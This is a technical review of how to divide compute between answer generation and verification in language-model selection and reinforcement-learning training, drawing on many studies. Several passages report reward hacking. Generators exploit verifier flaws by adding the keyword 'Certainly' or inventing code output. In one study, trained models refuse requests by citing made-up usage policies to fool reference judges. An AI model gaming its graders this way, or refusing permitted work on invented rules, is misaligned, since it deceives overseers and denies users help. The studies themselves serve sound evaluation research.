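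When a pipeline picks one answer, its precision ceiling depends on *t*/*f*, the ratio of the judge's true and false positive rates. Training depends on the difference between them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group average removes the effect of a constant false positive rate. What remains is a signal proportional to

*J* = *t* − *f*

The ratio *t*/*f* and the difference *J* can rank judges in opposite orders. Suppose a strict judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% and 25%. The strict judge's *t*/*f* is 30 and the lenient judge's is only 3.8, so the strict judge is better for choosing from a large pool. But *J* is 0.29 for the strict judge and 0.70 for the lenient one, so the lenient judge gives the generator a stronger signal on average.

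This reasoning assumes that the judge's errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The generator can learn to exploit systematic errors, but not random ones, by producing answers with that property. Each update then makes the wrongly rewarded answers more common.

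### One flawed verifier, used both ways

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, damaged a verifier in controlled ways and measured the effect on selection and on training. The generator, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, answered questions from GSM8K. The intact verifier compared each answer with the answer key. Hou either flipped a share of its verdicts at random or replaced it with a check of the answer's format alone.

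For selection, each version of the verifier chose from the same 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, each version supplied the reward for GRPO, and the intact verifier graded the trained model. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 0.209 to 0.772 in selection and from 0.183 to 0.444 in training. The table shows how much of those gains the damaged versions kept.

| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy | Selection gain kept | Training gain kept, two runs |
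|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.772 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 | Almost none | Not run |
| Format only | 0.213 | Almost none | 30% and 16% |

The training figures for 30% flips come from a different set of questions and an earlier point in training, because a technical failure interrupted the main test. On that set, the one usable run with 10% flips kept 99% of the gain. Hou did not train with 50% flips, but *J* would be zero at that rate, so the reward would contain no information about correctness.

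Flips hurt selection because even a few false positives can outnumber the correct answers to a hard question. With 10% flips, *t*/*f* is 9, so if the generator solves a question 5% of the time, the precision ceiling is 32%, however many answers it writes. In training, the flips push the generator in no consistent direction, and the algorithm averages them over 256 answers per step for 80 steps.

Hou also argues that flips only shift and shrink the expected reward, and that GRPO's normalisation and the optimiser cancel both effects. They don't cancel them fully, because flips also change the spread of rewards within a group. If 20% of answers are correct, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers falls to roughly 73% of its size without flips when 10% of rewards are flipped, and to 33% when 30% are. The optimiser can compensate by making larger updates, but this also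 amplifies the noise, which fits the losses Hou found at 30%.

The format check harmed training much more than 10% flips did. The model learned to use the required format 97% of the time, which earned it nearly the maximum reward, but its accuracy improved little.

The experiment is small, with only one training run for the intact verifier, so differences of a few points mean little. But the contrast between the two uses is much larger, since removing the 10% of random errors would add 24 percentage points to best-of-32 and nothing measurable to training. A team might therefore reasonably use a more accurate verifier to choose answers for users, even if it takes more compute, and keep the less accurate one for training.

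### Errors that a model learns to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added errors to a verifier for sums of decimal numbers, then trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on its rewards. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers or rejecting 50% of correct ones slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the models stopped using that format and then learned normally.

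Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed, so the rewards within a group no longer differed and learning stalled.

The verifier could also accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

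The verifier's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. Training could collapse completely even when the initial false positive rate was very low. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers unevenly around the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them evenly caused only a plateau, despite a higher error rate. Uneven errors probably reward the model for drifting away from the right answer.

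A team therefore has to keep measuring *f* on the generator's recent outputs, using a check it trusts more than the judge. For essays or research plans, that means paying experts to grade samples throughout training. If *f* is rising, the team should put the compute into a different kind of check.

### Many noisy rewards or fewer accurate ones

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses when less noisy rewards are worth spending more of the budget on, using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. Noise that averages zero leaves the expected update unchanged but adds variance, which shrinks as more answers are scored. A systematic bias stays the same size however many answers the algorithm averages over.

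Let *c* be the cost of scoring one answer and σ²(*c*) the variance of the noise at that price. A judging budget *B* pays for *B*/*c* answers, so the added variance is proportional to

*c* × σ²(*c*)

The team should choose the compute per reward that makes this product as small as possible. If doubling that compute more than halves the variance, the team should use the most accurate rewards available. If doubling it reduces the variance by less than half, the team should use the rewards that take the least compute and score more answers. When a reward is an average of independent verdicts, doubling the number of verdicts exactly halves the variance, so one verdict on each of 800 answers adds as much noise as eight verdicts on each of 100.

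That budget covers only judging, but a language model also has to write every extra answer and train on it. Suppose this costs *g* per answer and each check costs *v*. Let *s* be the variance that one noisy verdict adds, divided by the variance that would remain with a perfect judge. By the same reasoning, the best number of independent checks per answer is

√(*s* × *g*/*v*)

When *s* = 1, the best number of checks per answer is about three if a check uses a tenth as much compute as generating an answer, and one if it uses the same amount. The best number is lower if the judge repeats its own mistakes from one check to the next.

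*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) instead uses extra compute to sample several continuations from a point partway through the generator's answer, and estimates the reward from how they turn out. Sampling two continuations improved accuracy substantially for little extra compute. But when less than half of the original answer was kept, the estimate increasingly measured how hard the question was, and training made the model worse.

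### Judges that reason before answering

Real judges make both random and systematic errors, so these calculations can't determine how much compute to use on one. Raychev and colleagues ran the fullest test of this, using creative writing. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 pairs and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on them.

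Each size of judge came in two versions, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned first. Generators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders. Training skipped a pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Otherwise, online direct preference optimization trained the generator to make the preferred story more likely and the other less likely.

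Reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than answer-only judges did at every size. To see which judges trained better writers, the researchers had the reference compare stories from throughout training and converted the results to Elo ratings. The table shows the Elo lead of writers trained with answer-only judges, averaged over the five best points in each run.

| Generator | Judge | Answer-only lead, Elo points | 95% interval |
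|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +243 | 189 to 343 |

The mean lead of 107 points corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. The intervals account for uncertainty in the stored comparisons but not for variation between repeated training runs.

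By the end of training, generators trained by reasoning judges had also fallen further from their best rating, by 130 points on average compared with 60. Training the judge for longer could also make the generator worse. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time trained a better generator than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Raychev and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a judge may learn reasoning that supports the right verdict on human stories but becomes unreliable on the stories a model writes during training.

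The comparison has serious limits. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate labelled verdicts and the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning, so the difference in results may come from the training method. The reference was also an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from two of the settings, it chose the story from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

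Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best point opened with the same line.

The researchers also did not equalise compute. Doing so would probably make the reasoning judges look worse, since they use extra compute to write out their reasoning for every verdict and still usually trained worse models.

### A larger judge or a larger generator

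Raychev and colleagues found that making an answer-only judge larger was worthwhile. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. With reasoning judges, the average peaked at 1488 with 8 billion parameters and fell to 1437 with 14 billion.

Giving the generator the larger model scored higher with answer-only judges but lower with reasoning judges. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, and the reverse scored 1513. With reasoning judges, the pair with the larger generator scored 1402, and the pair with the larger judge scored 1488.

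Both arrangements have 12 billion parameters in total but use different amounts of compute. Training on a token takes about six FLOPs per parameter, while reading or writing one takes about two. In this setup, the generator writes each story and trains on it, a frozen copy of the generator reads it once, and the judge reads it twice. Each story token therefore takes about ten FLOPs per generator parameter and four per judge parameter, ignoring prompts and dropped pairs.

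By that count, the answer-only arrangement with the larger generator used about a third more compute than the reverse. It used about as much as the 4-billion-parameter generator with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and scored nearly the same (1645 against 1630). A team might then prefer the larger judge, because it runs only during training, while a larger generator uses more compute for every answer afterwards.

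A larger judge can also make training worse. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used probes as low-compute judges. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state to estimate whether an answer meets a criterion. The paper used probes on four sizes of Qwen3 to train the same 4-billion-parameter generator on science questions. The generator scored 0.232 before training.

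| Judge | Agreement with reference labels (macro-F1) | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Using the most accurate probe as the reward produced the worst model. The larger probes gave more scores near the ends of the scale, which left GRPO smaller differences within each group to learn from. In the creative-writing experiment, larger judges kept helping, possibly because they had to choose between two stories and so could not reduce the differences in reward this way.

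The experiment used one generator and one set of science questions. GPT-4o both labeled the probes' training data and scored the trained generators, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. The whole run took 8 hours and 52 minutes with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 11 hours and 12 minutes with the judge that wrote its verdicts.

### High scores from fooling the reference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that reasoning judges were better for training generators than answer-only judges. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on scores from a reference model, gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train generators on general instructions. Generators trained with answer-only judges of up to 14 billion parameters got rising scores from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Generators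 trained with reasoning judges reached very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

The generators got their high scores by learning to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and state that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On that benchmark's creative-writing prompts, a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers had already added instructions to the judging prompt to guard against manipulation.

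The reasoning judges therefore passed on the reference's weaknesses more effectively than the answer-only judges. People need to read some of the outputs even when a stronger judge's scores are rising.

The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently, which may help explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues first had their judges imitate the reference's written reasoning, and found this step essential, since reinforcement learning on the scores alone did not give the same advantage. Raychev and colleagues used a reference that wrote no reasoning, so their judges had none to imitate.

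The reasoning judge also used as much hardware as the generator. Liu and colleagues trained the generator on 32 Nvidia A100 chips and ran the judge on another 32. A full run took about 120 hours, so judging used about 3,840 chip-hours. They did not test whether those chips would have been more useful for training a larger generator or writing more answers.

### Dividing a training run

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, count a training run's total compute as the sum of what is used to write answers, score them and update the generator. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics with several kinds of reward, at roughly matched total FLOPs. The simplest reward was a check of the final answer, and the one that used the most compute was a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution.

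With simple rule-based rewards, the highest-reward runs used about 72% of their compute on updates. With the process reward model, that share was about 44% because scoring took part of the budget.

The best run with the process reward model got 71.4% of 500 test questions right, compared with 70.8% for the best run with final-answer checks, a difference of three questions. This is little evidence that a team with an answer key should spend compute on the larger judge.

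The best division also depended on the measure of success. Final-answer accuracy was usually highest in the setting with the most updates, while a judge of reasoning quality rated a setting with fewer updates higher. Wilhelm and Kao tested one model family with few repeated runs and do not claim a general rule.

In other systems, writing answers takes most of the time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a small model that learns to suggest ideas to a large, fixed model, which then writes 1,024 answers per problem. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, writing the answers took about 300 seconds, judging them about 85, and updating the small model 10. A judge twice as fast would shorten the step by about 10%, so a team should measure where its time goes before looking for a faster judge.

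Generating many answers per question also takes a lot of compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares groups of 64 and 5 answers on GSM8K. The model learned faster per question with groups of 64, but reached similar accuracy with groups of 5 using a fraction of the FLOPs.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If every answer takes the same amount of compute, adding questions lowers its error bound more than adding answers to each question. If reading the question also takes compute, the best number of answers per question grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between the compute for reading a question and the compute for writing an answer. For example, if reading a question took eight times as much compute and writing an answer took the same amount as before, the best number of answers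 would be four times as large.

Small groups of answers provide little training signal when the generator almost never succeeds. With one prompt Hou tried, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer and provide no signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

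### Training examples from weak or strong models

A team can also train a generator without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate good solutions, but must then decide which model should write them. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared solutions to MATH problems from Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the same compute, they could sample 30 solutions per problem from the smaller model or 10 from the larger. They kept the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key.

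The smaller model solved more of the problems at least once and produced more than twice as many different correct solutions per problem. It also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning more often. Training on its solutions still worked better for all three models the researchers trained, with relative gains of 2.0% to 5.8%. These included the 27-billion-parameter model, which learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

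The result was stronger for Gemini 1.5 models compared at equal prices. Thirty-five solutions from Flash cost as much as one from Pro and led to relative gains of 10.9% to 31.6% over the Pro solution. Five Flash solutions, at about a seventh of the price, still beat one from Pro. When each Gemma model produced one solution per problem, the larger model's data were better, so an experiment that ignored the difference in compute would have favoured the larger model.

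This advantage depended partly on the answer key. Without one, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong. Filtering them with a language model judge cut that to about 25%, and the larger Gemma model's solutions then trained slightly better models than the smaller model's. Flash still beat Pro without a key. But with no filter at all, two of the three trained models did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers.

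### Learning to verify before learning to generate

A team can use judging compute to teach the generator itself to judge. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, first trained a 36-billion-parameter model to decide whether programs were correct, then trained it to write programs. For the first stage, they used about 160,000 programs left over from earlier training runs and labeled by software tests. During this stage, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%.

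With the verification stage, the model's accuracy on 456 hard competition programming problems reached about 38%, compared with a levelling off at about 33% without it. Answers averaged roughly 70,000 tokens in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at checking its own work as it wrote.

The comparison was not at equal compute, because one model had an extra stage of training on verification. But verifying a program took about 10,000 tokens, and both stages used the same training setup, so the 420 verification steps shown generated about as many tokens as 60 steps of writing programs at full length. Accuracy without the verification stage had already levelled off, so 60 more steps of writing programs would probably not have closed the gap.

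This method needs reliable labels for the verification stage, which software tests can provide for programs. Mathematical proofs have no such tests. The DeepSeekMath-V2 team, Shao and colleagues, started with scores from human experts, but marking became slower as the generator wrote harder proofs with subtler faults. They therefore used extra verification to produce new labels in three steps:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof.
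2. For each analysis that reports a fault, a model reviews the claim *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most reviews confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a confirmed fault, the proof receives full marks. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Many analyses can find a fault that a single one would usually miss. If each has an independent 5% chance of finding it, at least one of 64 will find it about 96% of the time. The reviews can then remove many of the false alarms.

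The verifier is then trained on these compute-intensive labels, so it learns to detect similar faults in fewer attempts. The improved verifier supplies the rewards for the next round of training the generator, which starts from the verifier's weights. The heavy checking therefore improves many later verdicts, whereas extra checks on a single answer help only with that answer.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and they agreed well with experts in quality checks. But if every analysis misses a fault in a proof, the proof receives full marks and trains the next verifier to accept the same fault. A team using this method should therefore keep sending some full-mark proofs to human experts.

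## Can the split be chosen separately for each task?

A team can choose a split for each set of tasks by measuring its models on a small labelled sample. It can also adapt to a single task by stopping once a candidate passes. On tasks that software or an answer key can check, both approaches usually do at least as well as a fixed rule. But the gains are often only a few points, and they can disappear when the team can't tell which tasks the generator can solve.

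No fixed split works for every task because difficulty, verifier error and the compute needed per call all vary. Some programming problems need one candidate and one check, while others need hundreds of candidates. With the same number of candidates, judging each one nine times helped on GPQA's science questions but not on MATH-500. A large model may be the best generator at one budget and need too much compute at another.

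### Why the hardest tasks shouldn't always get the most attempts

An extra attempt helps only if it succeeds and all the others fail. If a task has a solve rate of *p* and already has *k* attempts, one more raises the chance of solving it by

*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*

This gain is small for an easy task, because an earlier attempt has probably succeeded, and for a very hard one, because the new attempt will probably fail. It is largest when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1), so a fifth attempt helps most on a task with a solve rate of 20%.

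Suppose a team has 16 attempts to divide between a task with a solve rate of 20% and one with a solve rate of 1%:

| Attempts on the 20% task | Attempts on the 1% task | Expected number of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.98 |

The last row shows the best possible split, which for 200 attempts is 22 on the easier task and 178 on the harder one. Giving harder tasks more attempts is therefore right only when the budget is large relative to their difficulty, and otherwise wastes attempts.

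In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) used stored answers from earlier experiments to measure how much this matters. The best published rule tested gives each task enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. Bae compared it with an equal split of 16 attempts per task and with the best possible split.

| Generator and tasks | Average solve rate | Gain from the best split | Share of that gain from the 95% rule |
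|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The rule used the true solve rates, so poor estimates can't explain its failure on the hard sets. More likely, almost every task in those sets reached the cap, which left a nearly equal split. With Pythia-1.4B, another rule, which sorts tasks into three tiers and gives the hardest tier the most attempts, did about three points worse than an equal split.

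A team can check which case it is in by multiplying the average solve rate by the planned attempts per task. On Bae's sets, the 95% rule achieved at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. None of the sets fell in between. In a survey of 221 papers on dividing compute between tasks, Bae found at least 13 whose rules give the hardest tasks the most attempts and never stop trying hopeless ones. Many of these rules were tested with budgets large enough for them to work well.

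### Planning from a labelled pilot

SPLIT, the planner in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, jointly chooses the generators, the number of candidates and the amount of checking. It first runs a pilot on tasks with known answers, usually with 32 candidates per task. From the pilot, it estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates, and how much repeated judge calls agree.

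SPLIT then uses the success formula from the section on candidate outputs to predict the accuracy of every arrangement that fits the budget. For example, if a candidate and a judge call each use 1 unit of compute, a budget of 64 units allows 32 candidates with one judge call each or 6 candidates with nine each. The planner picks the arrangement with the highest predicted accuracy and uses it for all the tasks.

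The paper tested the planner by running pilots on half of the tasks in each set and applying the chosen arrangements to the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below the best arrangement in hindsight, averaged over several budgets. "Strongest model" always samples from the most accurate generator. "Singhi exponents" adapts the power laws that Singhi and colleagues fitted for candidates and verifications, and "maximum verification" uses nine judge calls per candidate.

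| Tasks and verifier | SPLIT | Strongest model | Singhi exponents | Maximum verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 | 11.95 | Not tested |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MATH-500, eight judges | 0.06 | Not tested | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, eight judges | 0.02 | Not tested | 1.20 | 3.84 |

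The Singhi exponents did slightly better than the planner in two of these settings. The difference between SPLIT and "strongest model" on CodeContests with public tests could be due to chance. When the price per token was the same for every model, or rose only with the square root of model size, "strongest model" was the best possible choice there and beat SPLIT by about half a point.

Both fixed rules lost about 12 points on MATH because they returned nothing with a budget of 4 units. A sample from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes nearly nine times as much compute as one from the 8-billion-parameter version, which put it beyond that budget. SPLIT instead drew three samples from the smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. Any team would notice that it was getting no answers and change models, and either rule would then lose much less.

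SPLIT can choose well even when it predicts accuracy poorly. On MATH, its largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices fell only 0.54 points short. Most of the error came from differences between the two halves of the tasks, which shifted every arrangement's results similarly and hardly changed their ranking.

However, the planner needs a suitable model of the verifier. When it set an acceptance threshold for software patches on SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, little better than the 2.62 lost by always using a threshold of 0.5. A version that let the error rates vary between issues lost only 0.33. A team wouldn't know in advance which version to use, so the fairest figure is probably the 0.56 points lost when the planner used the pilot data to choose between them.

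### Stopping early and pooling the savings

The planner can also adapt during each task by stopping at the first accepted candidate. In a simulation on CodeContests, based on measured solve rates and verifier errors, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget and solved almost as many tasks.

Moving the savings to unsolved tasks raised the share solved from 11.0% to 11.7% with an average budget of 64 units per task, and from 15.3% to 16.0% with 256. With 4 or 16 units it made almost no difference. A more elaborate version updated its estimates after every rejection, then chose the task and generator with the best chance of a correct acceptance per unit of compute. It gained an average of 0.56 points over the original plan, but its advantage over stopping early and pooling the savings was small and could be due to chance.

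The gains were limited because no generator ever solved most of these tasks. With a weaker verifier, stopping at the first accepted output could also mean stopping at a false positive, and the updating method does not account for that risk.

### Saving the expensive check for promising candidates

When an accurate verifier uses a lot of compute, a pipeline can score every candidate with a reward model that uses little and send only some of them to the verifier. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) derives the best rule for doing this when the goal is to find one correct answer with the least expected compute.

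Let *c*_g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, *c*_v the cost of an expensive check, and *h* the probability that a candidate with a given score will pass. If the best method costs *J* on average from the start, a candidate that passes saves the cost of starting again, which is *J*. A check is therefore worthwhile when *h* × *J* is greater than *c*_v, or when *h* is above the threshold

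τ = *c*_v / *J*

The value of τ has to satisfy

*c*_v × E[max(*h* − τ, 0)] = τ × *c*_g

where E is the average over the candidates that the generator writes. The pipeline checks each candidate above the threshold, discards the rest, and stops when one passes.

For example, suppose a candidate takes 1 unit of compute to generate and 10 to check. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being right, while the others have a 2% chance. Checking only the high scorers takes an average of 2 units per candidate generated and finds a correct answer for 5% of them, so finding one takes 40 units on average. The threshold is then 10/40, or 25%, which separates the two groups. Checking every candidate would take about 162 units.

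In practice, these probabilities are unknown for a new task, so Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that works in rounds of increasing size. Each round generates new candidates, ranks them together with the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, and checks those with the highest scores. The method assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. They prove that the expected compute it uses is at most 154 times the best possible. That bound is too loose to help with a budget, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

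These covered 27 competition mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, with each check using ten times as much compute as each candidate. The adaptive method solved every problem, using an average of 1,819 units of compute in mathematics and 748 in programming. The most efficient fixed policy that also solved them all used 2.5 times as much compute in mathematics and 5.1 times as much in programming. (The paper's introduction gives 2.9 and 5.5, apparently for a stricter version that uses the same policy for every random ordering of the candidates.) With the same compute as the adaptive method, fixed policies succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

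Part of this saving comes from stopping early. The fixed policies ran all their planned checks even after one had passed, so ending the checks at the first success would narrow the gap.

The experiments also left out every problem for which the generator had produced no correct answer. In mathematics, that was 33 of the original 60. Generating and checking all 512 stored candidates for each of those would take 5,632 units per problem, or about 186,000 in total, while the adaptive method used 49,000 on the 27 solvable problems. With all 60 problems included, the adaptive method would use about 235,000 units and the fixed policy about 276,000, which is 1.2 times as much rather than 2.5. The published method has no rule for abandoning a problem, so a team that doesn't know which tasks are solvable would have to add one.

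### When a cheap verdict is enough

Many pipelines need a verdict on every answer, not just one correct answer per task. For these pipelines, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best policy sets two thresholds on the score from a verifier that uses little compute. It rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a verifier that uses more compute.

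The thresholds depend on the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as running a high-compute check, and rejecting a correct one is five times as bad. If the low-compute score *W* is the probability that the answer is right, accepting it has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *W*), rejecting it has an expected harm of 5 × *W*, and running the high-compute check counts as 1. The policy should therefore accept answers above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and check the rest.

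This calculation requires the low-compute verifier to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right, and likewise for other scores. To save any compute, the verifier must also be sharp, with many scores near 0 or 1. If 60% of all answers are right, a verifier that scores everything at 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but every answer would still go to the high-compute check.

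Kiyani and colleagues also developed a method for scores that may not be calibrated. It adjusts the thresholds after each verdict from the strong verifier, to keep the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects near chosen targets. It also sends a small random share of the cases with confident scores to the strong verifier. Otherwise, the weak verifier could start giving high scores to wrong answers, and the method would keep accepting them without detecting the error.

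On small Sudoku puzzles, where the verifiers checked each digit as the model placed it, using the high-compute verifier every time solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 high-compute checks per puzzle. The adaptive method solved 43.1% with 2.87 of these checks, and the low-compute verifier alone solved 33.6%. Reducing high-compute checks lowered accuracy more on the hardest MATH problems, because the low-compute verifier's scores were less decisive. The adaptive method solved 60% of them with 2 high-compute checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

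The method's error rates settled near their targets in these experiments, but its mathematical guarantee is much weaker. With 1,000 wrong answers and a 10% random share, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows a false acceptance rate more than 30 percentage points above its target. The targets also apply to averages over all answers, so the method could meet them while making many more mistakes on one type of task than on others.

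### Deciding which labels need a stronger judge

A team can use the same approach to produce labels for training. A judge that uses little compute labels every output, and a stronger judge or a human expert reviews the uncertain labels and a random share of the rest. The random share lets the team estimate how many mistakes remain in the unreviewed labels.

Suppose the low-compute judge confidently accepts 8,000 outputs and experts review a random 2% of them, or 160. If they find eight wrong, the best estimate is that about 400 of all the accepted outputs are wrong. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%, so the team would need more reviews before relying on a precise figure.

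A team is better off choosing some reviews at random than letting a trained auditor choose them all. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a solver that writes answers and an auditor that flags some of them for a resource-intensive review. If the auditor earns 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.5 for flagging a good one and loses another 0.1 for every flag, flagging lowers its expected reward once more than 60% of answers are good. Training would then teach the auditor to stop flagging, even though nearly 40% of answers might still be bad. Random reviews avoid this problem because they don't depend on the auditor's rewards.

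Agarwal and colleagues instead changed the rewards during training. In a programming experiment, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems overall than one trained with a simple fixed reward.

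When several judges are available, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, show that the team should use the one with the lowest value of

cost per call × variance of its scores

If one judge uses 1 unit of compute per score with a variance of 4, and another uses 5 units with a variance of 1, the products of compute and variance are 4 and 5. With 20 units, the team could average 20 scores from the first judge, for a variance of 0.20, or four from the second, for a variance of 0.25. The judge with the lowest product can differ from one answer to the next. To minimise the total squared error, each answer's share of the budget should be proportional to the square root of its lowest product. With the same compute per score, an answer whose scores have twice the standard deviation therefore gets twice the budget.

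This rule assumes that every judge's scores are right on average, because averaging can't remove a consistent bias. Lee and colleagues tested their method with scores from three language models and found smaller errors than when they divided the calls equally. The errors levelled off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the reference scores. The test assumed that all three judges cost the same, so it didn't examine the tradeoff between price and noise.

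The variances are unknown at first, so the method starts by calling every judge at least twice on every answer. With three judges, that takes at least six calls per answer before the method can choose a judge. This may be reasonable for a small evaluation that needs precise scores, but not for a training run that gives each answer one verdict. Estimating the variances for each type of task on a small sample would take fewer calls.

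### What it costs to adapt

The results for SPLIT don't count the compute used by the pilot. Its pilots on MATH used 64 problems with 32 candidates each. Generating these with both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models would take about 20,000 units of compute, where a unit is one sample from the smaller model. The pipeline would use the same amount to answer 1,250 problems at 16 units each, so a pilot makes sense only for a team with many similar tasks. If the outputs are essays or research plans, experts would also have to grade the pilot outputs, which could cost far more than generating them.

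A pilot also goes out of date, so the team has to repeat it whenever the generator changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports forecasts for 175 software agents. When the pilot contained only a few of the oldest agents, every method badly underestimated how many issues the later ones would solve.

Choosing which tasks should get more attempts requires information about each task. Bae tested this with a perfect verifier against a round-robin baseline, in which each unsolved task gets one attempt in turn. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, Pythia-1.4B solved 14.1% of MATH problems under round-robin. Favouring problems that looked solvable from a related model's past results raised that to 26.6%. Without information about individual problems, no method beat round-robin by more than 0.3 percentage points.

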